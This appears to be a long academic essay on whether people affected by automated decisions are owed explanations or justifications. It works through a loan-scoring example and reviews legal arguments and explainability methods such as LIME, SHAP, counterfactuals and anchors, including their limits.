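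A decision can have a true explanation without a sound justification, or the reverse. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, open formula for allocating donor organs that weighs all the right factors but also gives patients a worse chance if they drive a red sports car. A decision made with this formula would be easy to explain but impossible to defend. Conversely, suppose a loan applicant with an income of 40,000 euros, three years in the job and no missed payments should score 64, but a clerk enters the income as 30,000 euros. The score drops to 56 and the lender refuses the loan. The lender then tells the applicant that a missed payment was to blame, and that counting missed payments is lawful, relevant and proportionate. The justification for counting missed payments is sound, but the explanation is false and the applicant should have had the loan.

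A justification can also cover less than it seems to. Babic and colleagues point out that a law school might agree that only college grades and an admission test should count, without knowing which combination of the two picks the best students. Similarly, a good argument for counting missed payments does not justify taking off ten points for them. A rule that is sound in general can also be wrong for one person. Tajouri and colleagues invented a dialogue in which a refused borrower replies that their defaults came from a short illness and that they have paid on time since, and the lender agrees to look again. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, separate local justifications, which concern one person's outcome, from global ones, which concern the whole system.

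### Why a correct explanation may not be enough

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues from credit scoring in three steps:

1. Technical explanation methods arose from the needs of AI developers and answer those needs.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand the system and protect their interests.
3. The raw results of these methods do not give consumers such knowledge, and neither does a bare statement that the lender used AI.

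Górski concludes that the right to an explanation in European law should include a legal justification. A lender that gives customers only technical details creates a "regulatory fiction", in which it formally complies with transparency rules but the customer gains nothing.

This argument draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (how they defend it). Legal realists applied it to judges, whose intuitions and biases may sway a decision but do not appear among the reasons they publish. Nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired, and Górski thinks explanation methods often offer something comparable. A better model is the way Polish courts treat expert witnesses. Judges rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they are not allowed to simply write that an expert has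 decided the matter. Likewise, a bank that buys a score from an outside agency should have to give its own reasons.

Górski can cite earlier studies with lawyers in support of the first and third steps. The lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which an explanation method had highlighted the most important passages, and tax lawyers found such output completely unlike the material they usually work with. The studies did not include refused borrowers, though borrowers seem unlikely to do better.

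But the conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. A technical method can produce the statement "With 47,500 euros, we would have approved the loan", which an applicant can understand and act on even though it justifies nothing. Górski's own overview of the methods includes such counterfactuals, along with advice on what to change, such as cancelling credit cards. The three steps show that a lender must translate its technical results into something usable. Górski needs another premise to show that the lender must also defend its rule, and mentions it only briefly near the end: consumers have a right to contest the decision and need arguments to do so. Górski's idea of a justification is also broad enough to include the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions, so a lender could not write one without explaining a good deal.

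Kolářová and Schmude argue more directly that affected people need reasons. They make three claims.

- Justifications answer a question that people actually have. People tend to see a decision system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, so they ask why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. A list of influential inputs answers only the second question.
- Justifications shape whether people accept or contest a decision. Someone who shares the institution's aims may find an unfavourable outcome easier to accept. Someone who rejects those aims can choose a suitable way to object, in court or outside it.
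- Justifications encourage accountability. An organisation that has to state its goals and values has a reason to think about them while it is building the system, and outsiders can then compare its conduct with what it promised.

Kolářová and Schmude wrote a position paper and tested none of this on affected people. For the second claim, they cite a project in which local people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Participants could choose which values it should prioritise, such as travel time or the recipients' income, and they became more willing to accept decisions that favoured a destination other than their own. But helping to set priorities involves much more than reading somebody else's reasons for them. Making people more accepting is also not always good. If the applicant's file contains another person's missed payment, reading a persuasive defence of the scoring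 rule might lead them to decide against a complaint they would have won.

To show what a justification could look like, Kolářová and Schmude drafted information sheets for a system that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sheet gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong classification could harm jobseekers. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said it had followed. They suggest that a further sheet could report whether the system meets those principles in practice. Writing that sheet would require finding out what the system does.

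### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Babic and colleagues go furthest, arguing that affected people need a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They base this on a distinction between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason fully explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

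Babic and colleagues argue that explanation methods for black boxes are supposed to provide motivating reasons but cannot. LIME, for example, fits a simple straight-line formula to the model's behaviour around one case. If Steve and Stacey both apply for a loan, their formulas may have different weights, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation. Their criticism seems too hasty, because a local explanation does not have to hold for everyone. If Steve's formula correctly predicts what the model would do with slightly different facts about him, it gives him true and useful information, even if it is no use to Stacey.

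To argue for justification, Babic and colleagues compare a decision system to a trial judge. An American appeals court reviews whether the reasons in the judge's written opinion are good enough. It doesn't investigate whether the judge, as a former prosecutor, was privately inclined to believe the police. Even the judge may not know what actually determined the ruling. Babic and colleagues would judge automated decisions in the same way, by the reasons given for them. They also note that people have trusted paracetamol for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Clinical trials and regulators have given people good reason to trust it.

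An appeals court can ignore the judge's private motives partly because it has the trial record, with the evidence and the findings of fact. An applicant who receives only a justification has no such record, so the analogy with the appeals court supports less than it seems to. Babic and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. So a decision can have good stated reasons and still be improper because of what produced it.

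The comparison with neurons also does not count against every kind of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kortz made the same comparison in 2017 to show that an explanation does not have to trace a system's inner workings. An account of how the inputs led to the decision corresponds to the judge's findings on which facts counted, and no one thinks a court could leave those out.

### French university admissions

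Tajouri and colleagues applied their distinction to a real system. Since 2018, French school leavers have applied for university places through a national platform, Parcoursup, and applicants for master's courses use a similar one, Monmaster. Universities and their departments set their own selection criteria. Regional education authorities receive roughly 23,000 to 25,000 appeals a year from people who did not get a place. A single department can itself receive 500 to 1,000 requests, which universities often answer with standard text.

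The paper sorts both explanations and justifications into four types. Technical ones appeal to scientific soundness, norm-oriented ones to laws or moral standards, and expressive ones to sincerely held values. Communicative ones come out of a real exchange of arguments with the affected person. In the French case, Tajouri and colleagues found problems with all four:

- The ministry offered technical help that concentrated on the algorithm, when applicants wanted to know whether a particular course was a sensible choice for them.
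- The ministry could say that the system complied with the law. Rejected applicants with good grades mostly did not dispute this. They believed that a good student deserves the course of their choice, and legality is no answer to that.
- The ministry valued efficient matching, while families complained that the procedure was dehumanising.
- Applicants wanted to talk to the people who ran the courses and had almost no opportunity to do so.

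These findings rest mainly on a 2024 book about appeals against Parcoursup, and Tajouri and colleagues did not test whether better justifications would have satisfied anyone. The second problem suggests that they might not have. A lender would face the same difficulty if an applicant objected that giving points for years in a job is unfair to people on short contracts. The lender could prove that the rule is legal, but that would not answer the objection. Tajouri and colleagues also report that most rejected students asked for an explanation as well as a justification.

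The case also shows a weakness in how Tajouri and colleagues measure success. They count a justification as successful when the recipient finds the decision legitimate after reasoned deliberation. By that measure, a justification can fail because a parent will never accept the reasons, however good, or succeed with bad reasons because a student trusts the university. Tajouri and colleagues recognise that an organisation may choose its reasons strategically. A company that rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood could claim to be supporting the local economy, while its real aim is to keep out poorer or ethnic minority candidates.

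Something similar seems to have happened in French master's admissions. The rules forbid selection by grades, but the head of one law programme admitted that it selected by grades in practice. The justification recorded on the platform for rejecting a candidate was that they had reached a "satisfactory level", while successful candidates had an "excellent" one. To object to the use of grades, a candidate would first have had to find out about it.

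### The case for tracing the decision

If an organisation can write its reasons after the decision, affected people have a motive to ask what the system really did. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives the fullest moral argument that they are owed an answer, although she is not quite asking for an input-to-decision account. Her argument has four premises.

1. Some institutions have power over people's life chances, and people cannot realistically avoid them. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can make their interests known to decision-makers, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and have mistakes or unfairness put right. She calls this group of abilities informed self-advocacy.
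2. Complicated rules and opaque algorithms threaten these abilities.
3. Explanations protect them better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, since evidence of wrongdoing alone might be enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint based on that result alone. But his father was a retired lawyer, and most people in Behm's position would not have known what the test result meant or that they could object to it.

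Vredenburgh makes the same point about employers who use credit scores to choose staff. "We rejected you because of your credit score" is short and clear, but the applicant may still not know why a credit score should matter for the job. Employers use the score as a sign of trustworthiness, though it is doubtful that the score is a good one. An applicant who doesn't know the employer's reason can't point out that it is bad. For people who want to influence a rule or hold someone to account for it, Vredenburgh therefore requires the rule plus the main reasons in its favour, which amounts to a modest justification. For people who want to plan ahead, she requires the rule plus general knowledge of what tends to bring about the result it rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay.

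She does not require the causal history of each decision. To show that people can manage without it, she describes an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had produced their own notice.

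This worked because the error lay in the rule and people knew what they had earned each fortnight. A published formula, however well justified, would not help the applicant whose file contains another person's missed payment. That applicant needs to see the record. Vredenburgh would probably answer that experts should help such applicants for free, since she wants institutions to pay for people who can guide others through their rules. Her example is Indiana, which automated welfare decisions and began sending refusals for "failure to cooperate". Before that, a state senator recalled, people could phone their caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing. But a caseworker who told them this was giving an input-to-decision account.

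Forbidden factors are another reason to trace how the decision was made. A lender justifying a decision discusses the factors it is willing to defend. If its model also took off points for living in a certain district, a defence of the missed-payment rule could be entirely true and still omit the district. Someone could discover that penalty only by changing the address on an application and checking whether the score changed.

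Babic and colleagues answer the complaint about reasons composed afterwards by arguing that if missed payments predict default, that is a good reason for counting them, no matter who states it or when. They are right about the rule, but a refusal letter usually also claims that the lender refused for this reason, and that claim can be false even if the reason is good. The problem may grow as organisations use language models to write justifications. Górski thinks that such a model could turn a case file into a "seemingly convincing" justification, but warns that these models sometimes present false information as fact, and proposes backing them up with logical rules written by experts. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justification at all, because it requires moral judgment.

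### Checking a justification without knowing what the system did

The lender's sentence, "counting missed payments is lawful, relevant and proportionate", contains three claims that need different evidence. A lawyer can check the first by reading the law. A statistician can check the second by using repayment records to find out whether people who have missed a payment default more often. Neither has to look at the lender's system. But nobody can judge whether the penalty is proportionate without knowing that a missed payment takes off 10 points and that approval requires 60.

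The sentence also rests on the assumptions that the system applied this rule and that this applicant missed a payment. If either is false, the three claims may all be true and still have nothing to do with the refusal.

A defender of justification can reply that decisions should be judged by their results. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that has too few places during a flu outbreak and treats the sickest patients first. An outsider can check whether the hospital followed this principle by comparing the patients it treated with those it did not. Suppose the comparison also shows that the hospital refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. If the White patients were sicker, the principle still justifies the decisions, but it may not if the hospital's measure of sickness missed serious illness more often in Black patients. The results alone cannot show which explanation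 is correct, so somebody has to find out how the system measured sickness and where it went wrong.

In another of their examples, an algorithm for kidney transplants ranks fifty older White patients in poor health ahead of fifty younger, healthier Black patients. The authors find this order hard to justify, but think it might be defensible if it had come from a fair random draw. So the same list could be acceptable or outrageous depending on how it was produced.

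A justification of a particular decision therefore needs at least some explanation to support it. Kolářová and Schmude concede this, warning that without evidence from explanations, an organisation could adjust its justifications to please readers while the system discriminates. But the explanation can be modest. To check the lender's three claims, people need the recorded inputs, the threshold, and a reliable account of how the result changes when the inputs change. They don't need to follow the computation inside a neural network.

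### Two doubts about explanation

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. In Krishnan's view, people who treat opacity as the problem overlook solutions that don't require interpreting the algorithm. For example, a regulator can look for discrimination in a lender's approval rates without examining the model.

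Krishnan's argument is convincing against the demand that every model be readable. It is less convincing against the input-to-decision account, which can be correct even if the model's workings stay hidden. Statistics also cannot settle an individual case, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz observed, so the applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment still needs to learn what the record contains.

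*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025), a paper on the limits of explanation rights in European law, argues that legal and machine reasoning do not match. Lawyers expect an explanation to identify causes and to show that a decision was normatively right, and most machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. Suppose the lender had based its ten-point penalty on old loans, in which borrowers with a missed payment defaulted more often. That group pattern supports a prediction, but a court may want to know why the lender was entitled to hold it against this person. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" does not answer that question, and the paper argues that counterfactuals in general do not close the gap between legal and machine reasoning. It proposes a four-part test, the "legitimacy bridge", for whether an explanation is legally adequate, and accepts that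 explanations can still help auditors.

The mismatch is real, but it shows only that a justification cannot come from the model itself. The lender's managers chose to rely on the old loans, and they can try to defend that choice in ordinary language. An explanation may also be necessary for legal accountability even if it is not sufficient, as the unchecked record suggests.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object to any general right to an explanation, which they consider often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. They call for a more precise understanding of when and why explanations matter.

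### Which account could serve which need

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several different needs as one. Interviews are a better guide to how often affected people have each need, but it is possible to say before interviewing anyone which kind of account could help with each.

- Understanding the decision calls for an input-to-decision account. If the person is puzzled about why a factor should count at all, as with credit scores in hiring, they also need the reasons for the rule.
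- Correcting wrong data requires an input-to-decision account that includes the inputs as recorded, which a justification does not supply.
- Obtaining recourse, in the sense of getting a different result next time, also depends on an input-to-decision account, because reasons for the rule will not tell applicants how many points they are short.
- Contesting the rule calls for a justification, together with an accurate description of the rule. Without the justification, the applicant has to guess which arguments to answer, and without the description they may attack a rule that the lender never applied.
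- Assigning responsibility takes more than either. Someone has to disclose who designed the system and who could have overruled the score. The calculation then shows whether staff and software followed the rule, and the justification gives a standard for judging the people who made it.
- Being treated with respect is the need for which a justification seems best suited. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, in *Lost in Translation*, write that giving reasons to an affected person acknowledges their human agency. A lender that gives its honest reasons and listens to the reply treats the applicant as someone who can judge them. If it makes up the reasons afterwards, it does the opposite, and the applicant can tell the difference only with some knowledge of how the lender really decided.

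## Mathematical results on recovering reasons from inputs and outputs

An applicant who doubts the lender's stated reasons can rarely look inside its system. Usually, the applicant or an auditor can only submit altered applications and compare the results. This can reveal a lot, but even a complete set of results would leave one question open.

Suppose a second lender never calculates a score. It works out how much each applicant has to earn, in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who earns at least that:

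required income = 50 − 5 × years in current job + 12.5 × missed payments

The refused applicant would need 50 − 15 + 12.5 = 47.5 and earns 40, so this lender refuses too. Its rule is the first lender's formula rearranged, so the two lenders make the same decision about every possible applicant. But the second lender never calculates a score of 54 or uses a threshold of 60. If it wrote "You scored 54 and needed 60", it would misdescribe its process, although every prediction the applicant drew from the letter would be correct.

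No one can tell these two lenders apart by submitting test applications, however many, so the mechanism stays hidden. This matters to someone who wants to know what the managers decided, though not to an applicant who only wants the loan. The managers at one lender set a penalty of ten points, while those at the other demanded an extra 12,500 euros of income.

### Dividing the result among the inputs

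LIME and SHAP, the attribution methods that came up most often in the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, both work by varying inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case:

1. Invent a large number of applicants whose data resemble the real applicant's.
2. Run the lender's model on each of them.
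3. Fit a simple weighted sum of the inputs to the results.
4. Report the weights as the explanation.

If the lender's model returns scores, LIME recovers the weights 0.8, 4 and −10 exactly, because the model is itself a weighted sum. If the model returns only yes or no, the weights LIME finds depend on which applicants it generates. Suppose they all have three years in the job and one missed payment, and earn between 33,000 and 47,000 euros. The lender refuses them all, so the fitted line is flat and income gets a weight of zero. If the incomes go up to 60,000 euros, the weight becomes positive.

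Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues made a similar objection to LIME's random sampling in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). Their method, LORE, searches for a balanced set of similar inputs, some with the same decision and some with the opposite one. It then fits a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs) and extracts one rule that explains the decision and others that describe changes that would reverse it.

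SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It needs something to compare the applicant with. In the simplest version, this is one reference applicant. Starting from the reference applicant's data, one swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time and records how much the score changes with each swap. The change may depend on the order of the swaps, so one repeats this for every possible order (there are six for three inputs) and takes the average. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

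share of input j = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

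In the loan formula, the order in which inputs are swapped makes no difference, because each input adds or subtracts its points regardless of the others. A reference applicant with an income of 50,000 euros, five years in the job and no missed payments scores 80. Swapping in the refused applicant's income, which is 10,000 euros lower, takes off 8 points at 0.8 points per thousand. Having two fewer years in the job takes off another 8 at 4 points per year, and the missed payment takes off 10. The shares are quite different if the reference applicant has 60,000 euros, four years in the job and one missed payment, and so scores 74. Income then takes off 16 points, time in the job takes off 4, and the missed payment takes off none.

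| Compared with | Reference score | Income | Time in job | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 euros, 5 years, 0 missed | 80 | −8 | −8 | −10 | −26 |
| 60,000 euros, 4 years, 1 missed | 74 | −16 | −4 | 0 | −20 |
| The average of these two | 77 | −12 | −6 | −5 | −23 |

Every row is exact, and its shares add up to the gap between the reference score and 54. Yet the missed payment is the largest factor in the first comparison and contributes nothing in the second. In practice, SHAP usually compares the applicant with the average of a group, as in the last row, so whoever chooses the group influences which factor ranks highest.

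An input can also make a difference when its share is zero. The refused applicant and the second reference applicant have both missed a payment, so the missed payment cannot account for the gap between them, but the refused applicant would have got the loan without it.

The shares change again if the decision is divided up instead of the score. With the 80-point reference applicant, making any one or two of the swaps still leaves at least 62 points, and only making all three leads to a refusal. Each input therefore gets a third of the responsibility. With the 74-point reference applicant, the lower income alone reduces the score to 58, which is enough for a refusal, so income gets all the responsibility.

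### How often the methods disagree

Two even simpler methods rank the inputs of the loan formula in opposite orders. The gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input, ranks the missed payment first and income last. Multiplying each rate by the applicant's value for that input reverses the order.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often attribution methods disagree on real data. They applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. On COMPAS, a set of records on 4,937 American defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending, the two simple methods consistently disagreed strongly. For a number of defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods tended to rank the inputs to a neural network in opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles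 by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

They also interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often met such disagreements at work. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study, people either settled the disagreement with an arbitrary rule, such as always choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

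The two methods can disagree and both be correct. The gradient measures how much a small change in an input would matter, while the product gives the number of points the input contributed. Even opposite signs can both be correct. Compared with somebody who earns 30,000 euros, the applicant's income has a share of +8. If a letter reports "income: −8" without stating the comparison, the applicant can't tell what the number measures.

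### Testing a stated reason

An explanation that makes predictions is easier to check. Suppose the lender writes, "We refused you because of a missed payment." Read as a rule, this means that applicants like this one get the loan if they have no missed payments and otherwise don't. Any one of three changes would be enough for approval: an income of 47,500 euros, four and a half years in the job, or no missed payment. The rule correctly predicts approval for the last change. It wrongly predicts refusal for the other two, because the missed payment is still there, so it is right about one change in three.

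The same rule can score much higher on a different test. If the tester also tries incomes of 41,000, 42,000 and so on up to 47,000 euros, the rule correctly predicts all seven refusals, and its score rises to eight out of ten. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases were tested. Applicants care about the cases where the decision changes.

Researchers have many other ways of scoring faithfulness. For LIME, one can take the average squared gap between the fitted sum and the model's real output over nearby cases. Another approach removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model without them, and checks how much worse it becomes. Outsiders can't use this approach because they can't retrain the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality,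 sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found no agreed standard. One difficulty is that nobody has a known correct explanation of a complicated model to compare other explanations with. When an explanation looks strange, people cannot tell whether the method has failed or the model is strange.

Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that faithfulness and plausibility do not necessarily go together. "We refused you because of a missed payment" sounds reasonable, and few applicants would think to test it.

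### Two grounds for one refusal

Doshi-Velez and Kortz proposed asking whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. This test works well for the loan formula, but it would fail for a third lender that refused anyone who earned less than 45,000 euros or had missed any payment. If the applicant had earned 50,000 euros, this lender would still have refused because of the missed payment. Without the missed payment, it would still have refused because of the income. By this test neither factor mattered, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal.

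Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed it in a formal theory of "actual causes", which describes a situation as variables linked by equations. In their 2005 version, a factor can be a cause even if changing it alone would have made no difference, as long as changing it would have made a difference under some permitted hypothetical setting of the other variables. If the applicant had not missed a payment, for instance, the decision would have depended on income, so low income is a cause of the refusal. By the same reasoning, so is the missed payment. The theory restricts which hypothetical settings are permitted, because otherwise almost anything could be a cause.

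Halpern later revised the definition so that one may hold other variables only at their actual values. Low income and the missed payment are then two parts of one cause, rather than two separate causes. Both versions avoid the absurd answer that nothing caused the refusal, and the difference between them should have little effect on what the lender writes.

Another reply is to look for a minimal sufficient reason, a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, but would not if any fact were left out. The third lender had two such reasons, an income of 40,000 euros and a missed payment. The applicant can get the loan only if neither applies. A letter that named only the income would be true, but it could lead the applicant to find better-paid work and then be refused again.

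The idea is less helpful for the original formula. No single fact or pair of facts guarantees a refusal, because a long enough time in the job can make up for a low income and a missed payment. The only sufficient reason is all three inputs together. This means that changing any one of them by enough would reverse the decision, but an applicant who asks "why was I refused?" would only get back the information they put on the application form.

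Anchors, a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, relaxes the guarantee. An anchor is a rule, such as "income under 42,000 euros and at least one missed payment", together with its precision, the proportion of applicants fitting the rule who get the same decision. These rules are shorter than strict sufficient reasons, but they may have exceptions, and the applicant could be close to one.

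### Many routes to an approval

Counterfactual explanations are supposed to describe the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. In the loan case, many changes would have been enough, and which is smallest depends on the units, even though the lender's rule stays the same. The figures below leave out the missed payment, which nobody can undo, and use straight-line distance. With income in thousands of euros and time in years, the smallest change that leads to approval is about 290 euros more a year and about seventeen more months in the job. With income in tens of thousands of euros, it is 6,000 euros more a year and less than four more months.

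Software that searches for counterfactuals has to make such choices too. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who applies for a loan of 10,000 and is refused. LORE finds two ways to reverse the refusal: being over 25 and asking for no more than 5,000, or having a clerk's job and a car. LORE selects the rules that change the fewest conditions, and these two tie. But the applicant could start looking for a job now, while meeting the age condition would take years.

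Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined such choices in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They found that these explanations are useful only if several easily overlooked conditions hold. One is that a person can act to change an input without changing the others. Moving to a better-paid job with a new employer fails this condition, because it raises income but also resets time in the job. Another is that the lender's data can be used to compare how difficult different changes are. Those data may show that incomes vary more than time in the job, but not whether this applicant could get a raise.

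The advice must also suit the rest of the person's life. Staying in the same job for eighteen months would secure the loan, but it might mean turning down a better career. Barocas and colleagues also point out that such advice is based on the assumptions that the model is stable, that increasing a favorable feature never hurts the applicant's chances, and that the outcome is a yes or no. If the lender raises its threshold to 65 in the meantime, the applicant who waited eighteen months will have 60 points and be refused again. And a lender that also sets interest rates could approve the loan on terms that the applicant can't afford.

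Barocas and colleagues also worried about how much power this leaves with the decision-maker. A lender with a dozen true counterfactuals to choose from can send the one least likely to cause a complaint.

### What attribution cannot guarantee

In the loan formula, an extra thousand euros of income adds 0.8 points at every income level. In a machine-learned model, the effect can vary with income. Suppose a model also adds up separate points for each input and, like the formula, gives the applicant 54 points at 40,000 euros and 62 at 50,000. Between those incomes, however, the score falls to 53 at 42,000 euros before climbing. When the applicant is compared with somebody who earns 50,000 euros, income's share is still exactly −8. An applicant who takes this as a reason to earn more and gets a raise from 40,000 to 42,000 euros will lose a point.

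Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their main theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the reference group.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's share is the one it would get from its own function alone.
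- The reference group includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models are varied enough. They must include ones that behave in any given way within that range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks qualify.

SHAP is complete and linear, and so is another popular method, Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the case. Suppose a user wants to know which of two things the model does near this applicant, such as whether its score rises or falls with income. The user may apply any test they like, as long as it relies only on the shares. The theorem says that

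specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the guaranteed chances of recognising one behaviour and the other. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and so does just as well. The proof shows that for any share and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that has both. A rising model and a falling one can therefore have the same share, and no test of the shares can separate them.

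This is a worst-case result, so SHAP might be more reliable on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and used attribution to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

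The theorem does not apply to simple models. For a weighted sum, dividing each share by the difference from the reference gives the weight, as in −8 ÷ −10 = 0.8. This fails where the applicant and the reference have the same value, as with the missed payment in the second comparison, because the share and the difference are both zero. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered cases to find out.

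Günther and colleagues asked a broader question that also covers counterfactuals and anchors. Suppose someone knows what type of model a lender uses and what it decided in one case. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of results for other cases that was possible given what the person already knew. The loan formula easily meets this definition. Someone who knows that the model is a weighted sum, and learns the score of 54 and the weights 0.8, 4 and −10, can work out that the starting points must be 20 and predict every other applicant's score.

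For more flexible types of model, the same explanations may rule out nothing. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. The same holds for anchors, unless their precision is 100%. The closest counterfactual is informative for every type of model studied, because everybody nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. But most software finds only a fairly close one. Then "With 47,500 euros, we would have approved the loan" establishes the decision for only that one case, and a sufficiently erratic model could still refuse somebody with 48,000. More explanations don't help, as long as their number is finite.

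That standard is very strict because Günther and colleagues count only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Few lenders would approve someone at 47,500 euros and refuse them at 48,000, so an applicant could reasonably expect that this one wouldn't. Günther and colleagues leave such reasoning about probability to future research. Their result doesn't undermine the advice to run the model again. A test at 48,000 euros would show the decision at that amount, which may be all this applicant needs to know.

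### Whether the decision was wrong

People often want an explanation because they suspect a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) investigate whether popular explanation methods can show that a decision was wrong by a lender's own standards. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid the loan. It is epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true data imply a chance of repayment above the lender's threshold, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

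Earlier writers had suggested that people could find mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues worked out what would follow in three situations, assuming each time that common sense is right:

- A counterfactual shows that someone almost identical would have got a different decision, although such similar people should be treated alike.
- LIME gives an input the wrong sign, so that, for example, asking for a larger loan seems to improve the chance of approval.
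- An anchor shows that the model treats certain facts as enough for a refusal, when other facts about the applicant should have been enough for an approval.

In each case, the conflict proves at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. Suppose a lender refuses people at 47,400 euros and approves them at 47,500, and that these two groups deserve the same decision. One of the decisions must then be wrong, but it could be the approval. The conflict with LIME proves even less, because the model may have misjudged somebody's chance of repayment without changing any decision.

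Three kinds of evidence have been proposed that could justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between models, since training on the same data can produce many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve this applicant while 70 would refuse. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person, provided that the recorded data are right. That seems a good reason for a human to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, since most of the models support it.

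Another kind of evidence is a fact that the lender never considered and that should outweigh the rest, such as savings large enough to cover the loan. The last kind is proof that an input was wrong. If the applicant can prove that the missed payment was somebody else's, and the model approves the corrected application, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model.

The paper's title is a little too pessimistic on this last point. An ordinary counterfactual can reveal a wrongly recorded missed payment if the lender happens to send the one that mentions it, though the applicant still has to prove the error.

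Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise want people to be able to query the model, and also to see the data it used. In the example of the wrong record, one query could be enough to reveal the error. The applicant enters 40,000 euros, three years and no missed payments, and the model returns an approval. Since the lender refused an applicant with exactly those facts, it must have used different data or made some other mistake.

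Lenders may object that such queries reveal their models. Four well-chosen queries that return scores would reveal all four numbers in the loan formula. Queries that return only yes or no reveal less, and the applicant with the wrong record needs only one of them.

### What interpretable models avoid

A lender that uses and publishes a simple formula avoids many of these difficulties. Nobody has to approximate the model, so Rudin's main worry about explaining black boxes, that the approximation could be unfaithful, doesn't apply. Anyone can calculate whether a proposed change would be enough to change the decision, and can check a stated reason against every relevant case. The impossibility results for attribution don't prevent this, because the user can work with the formula itself.

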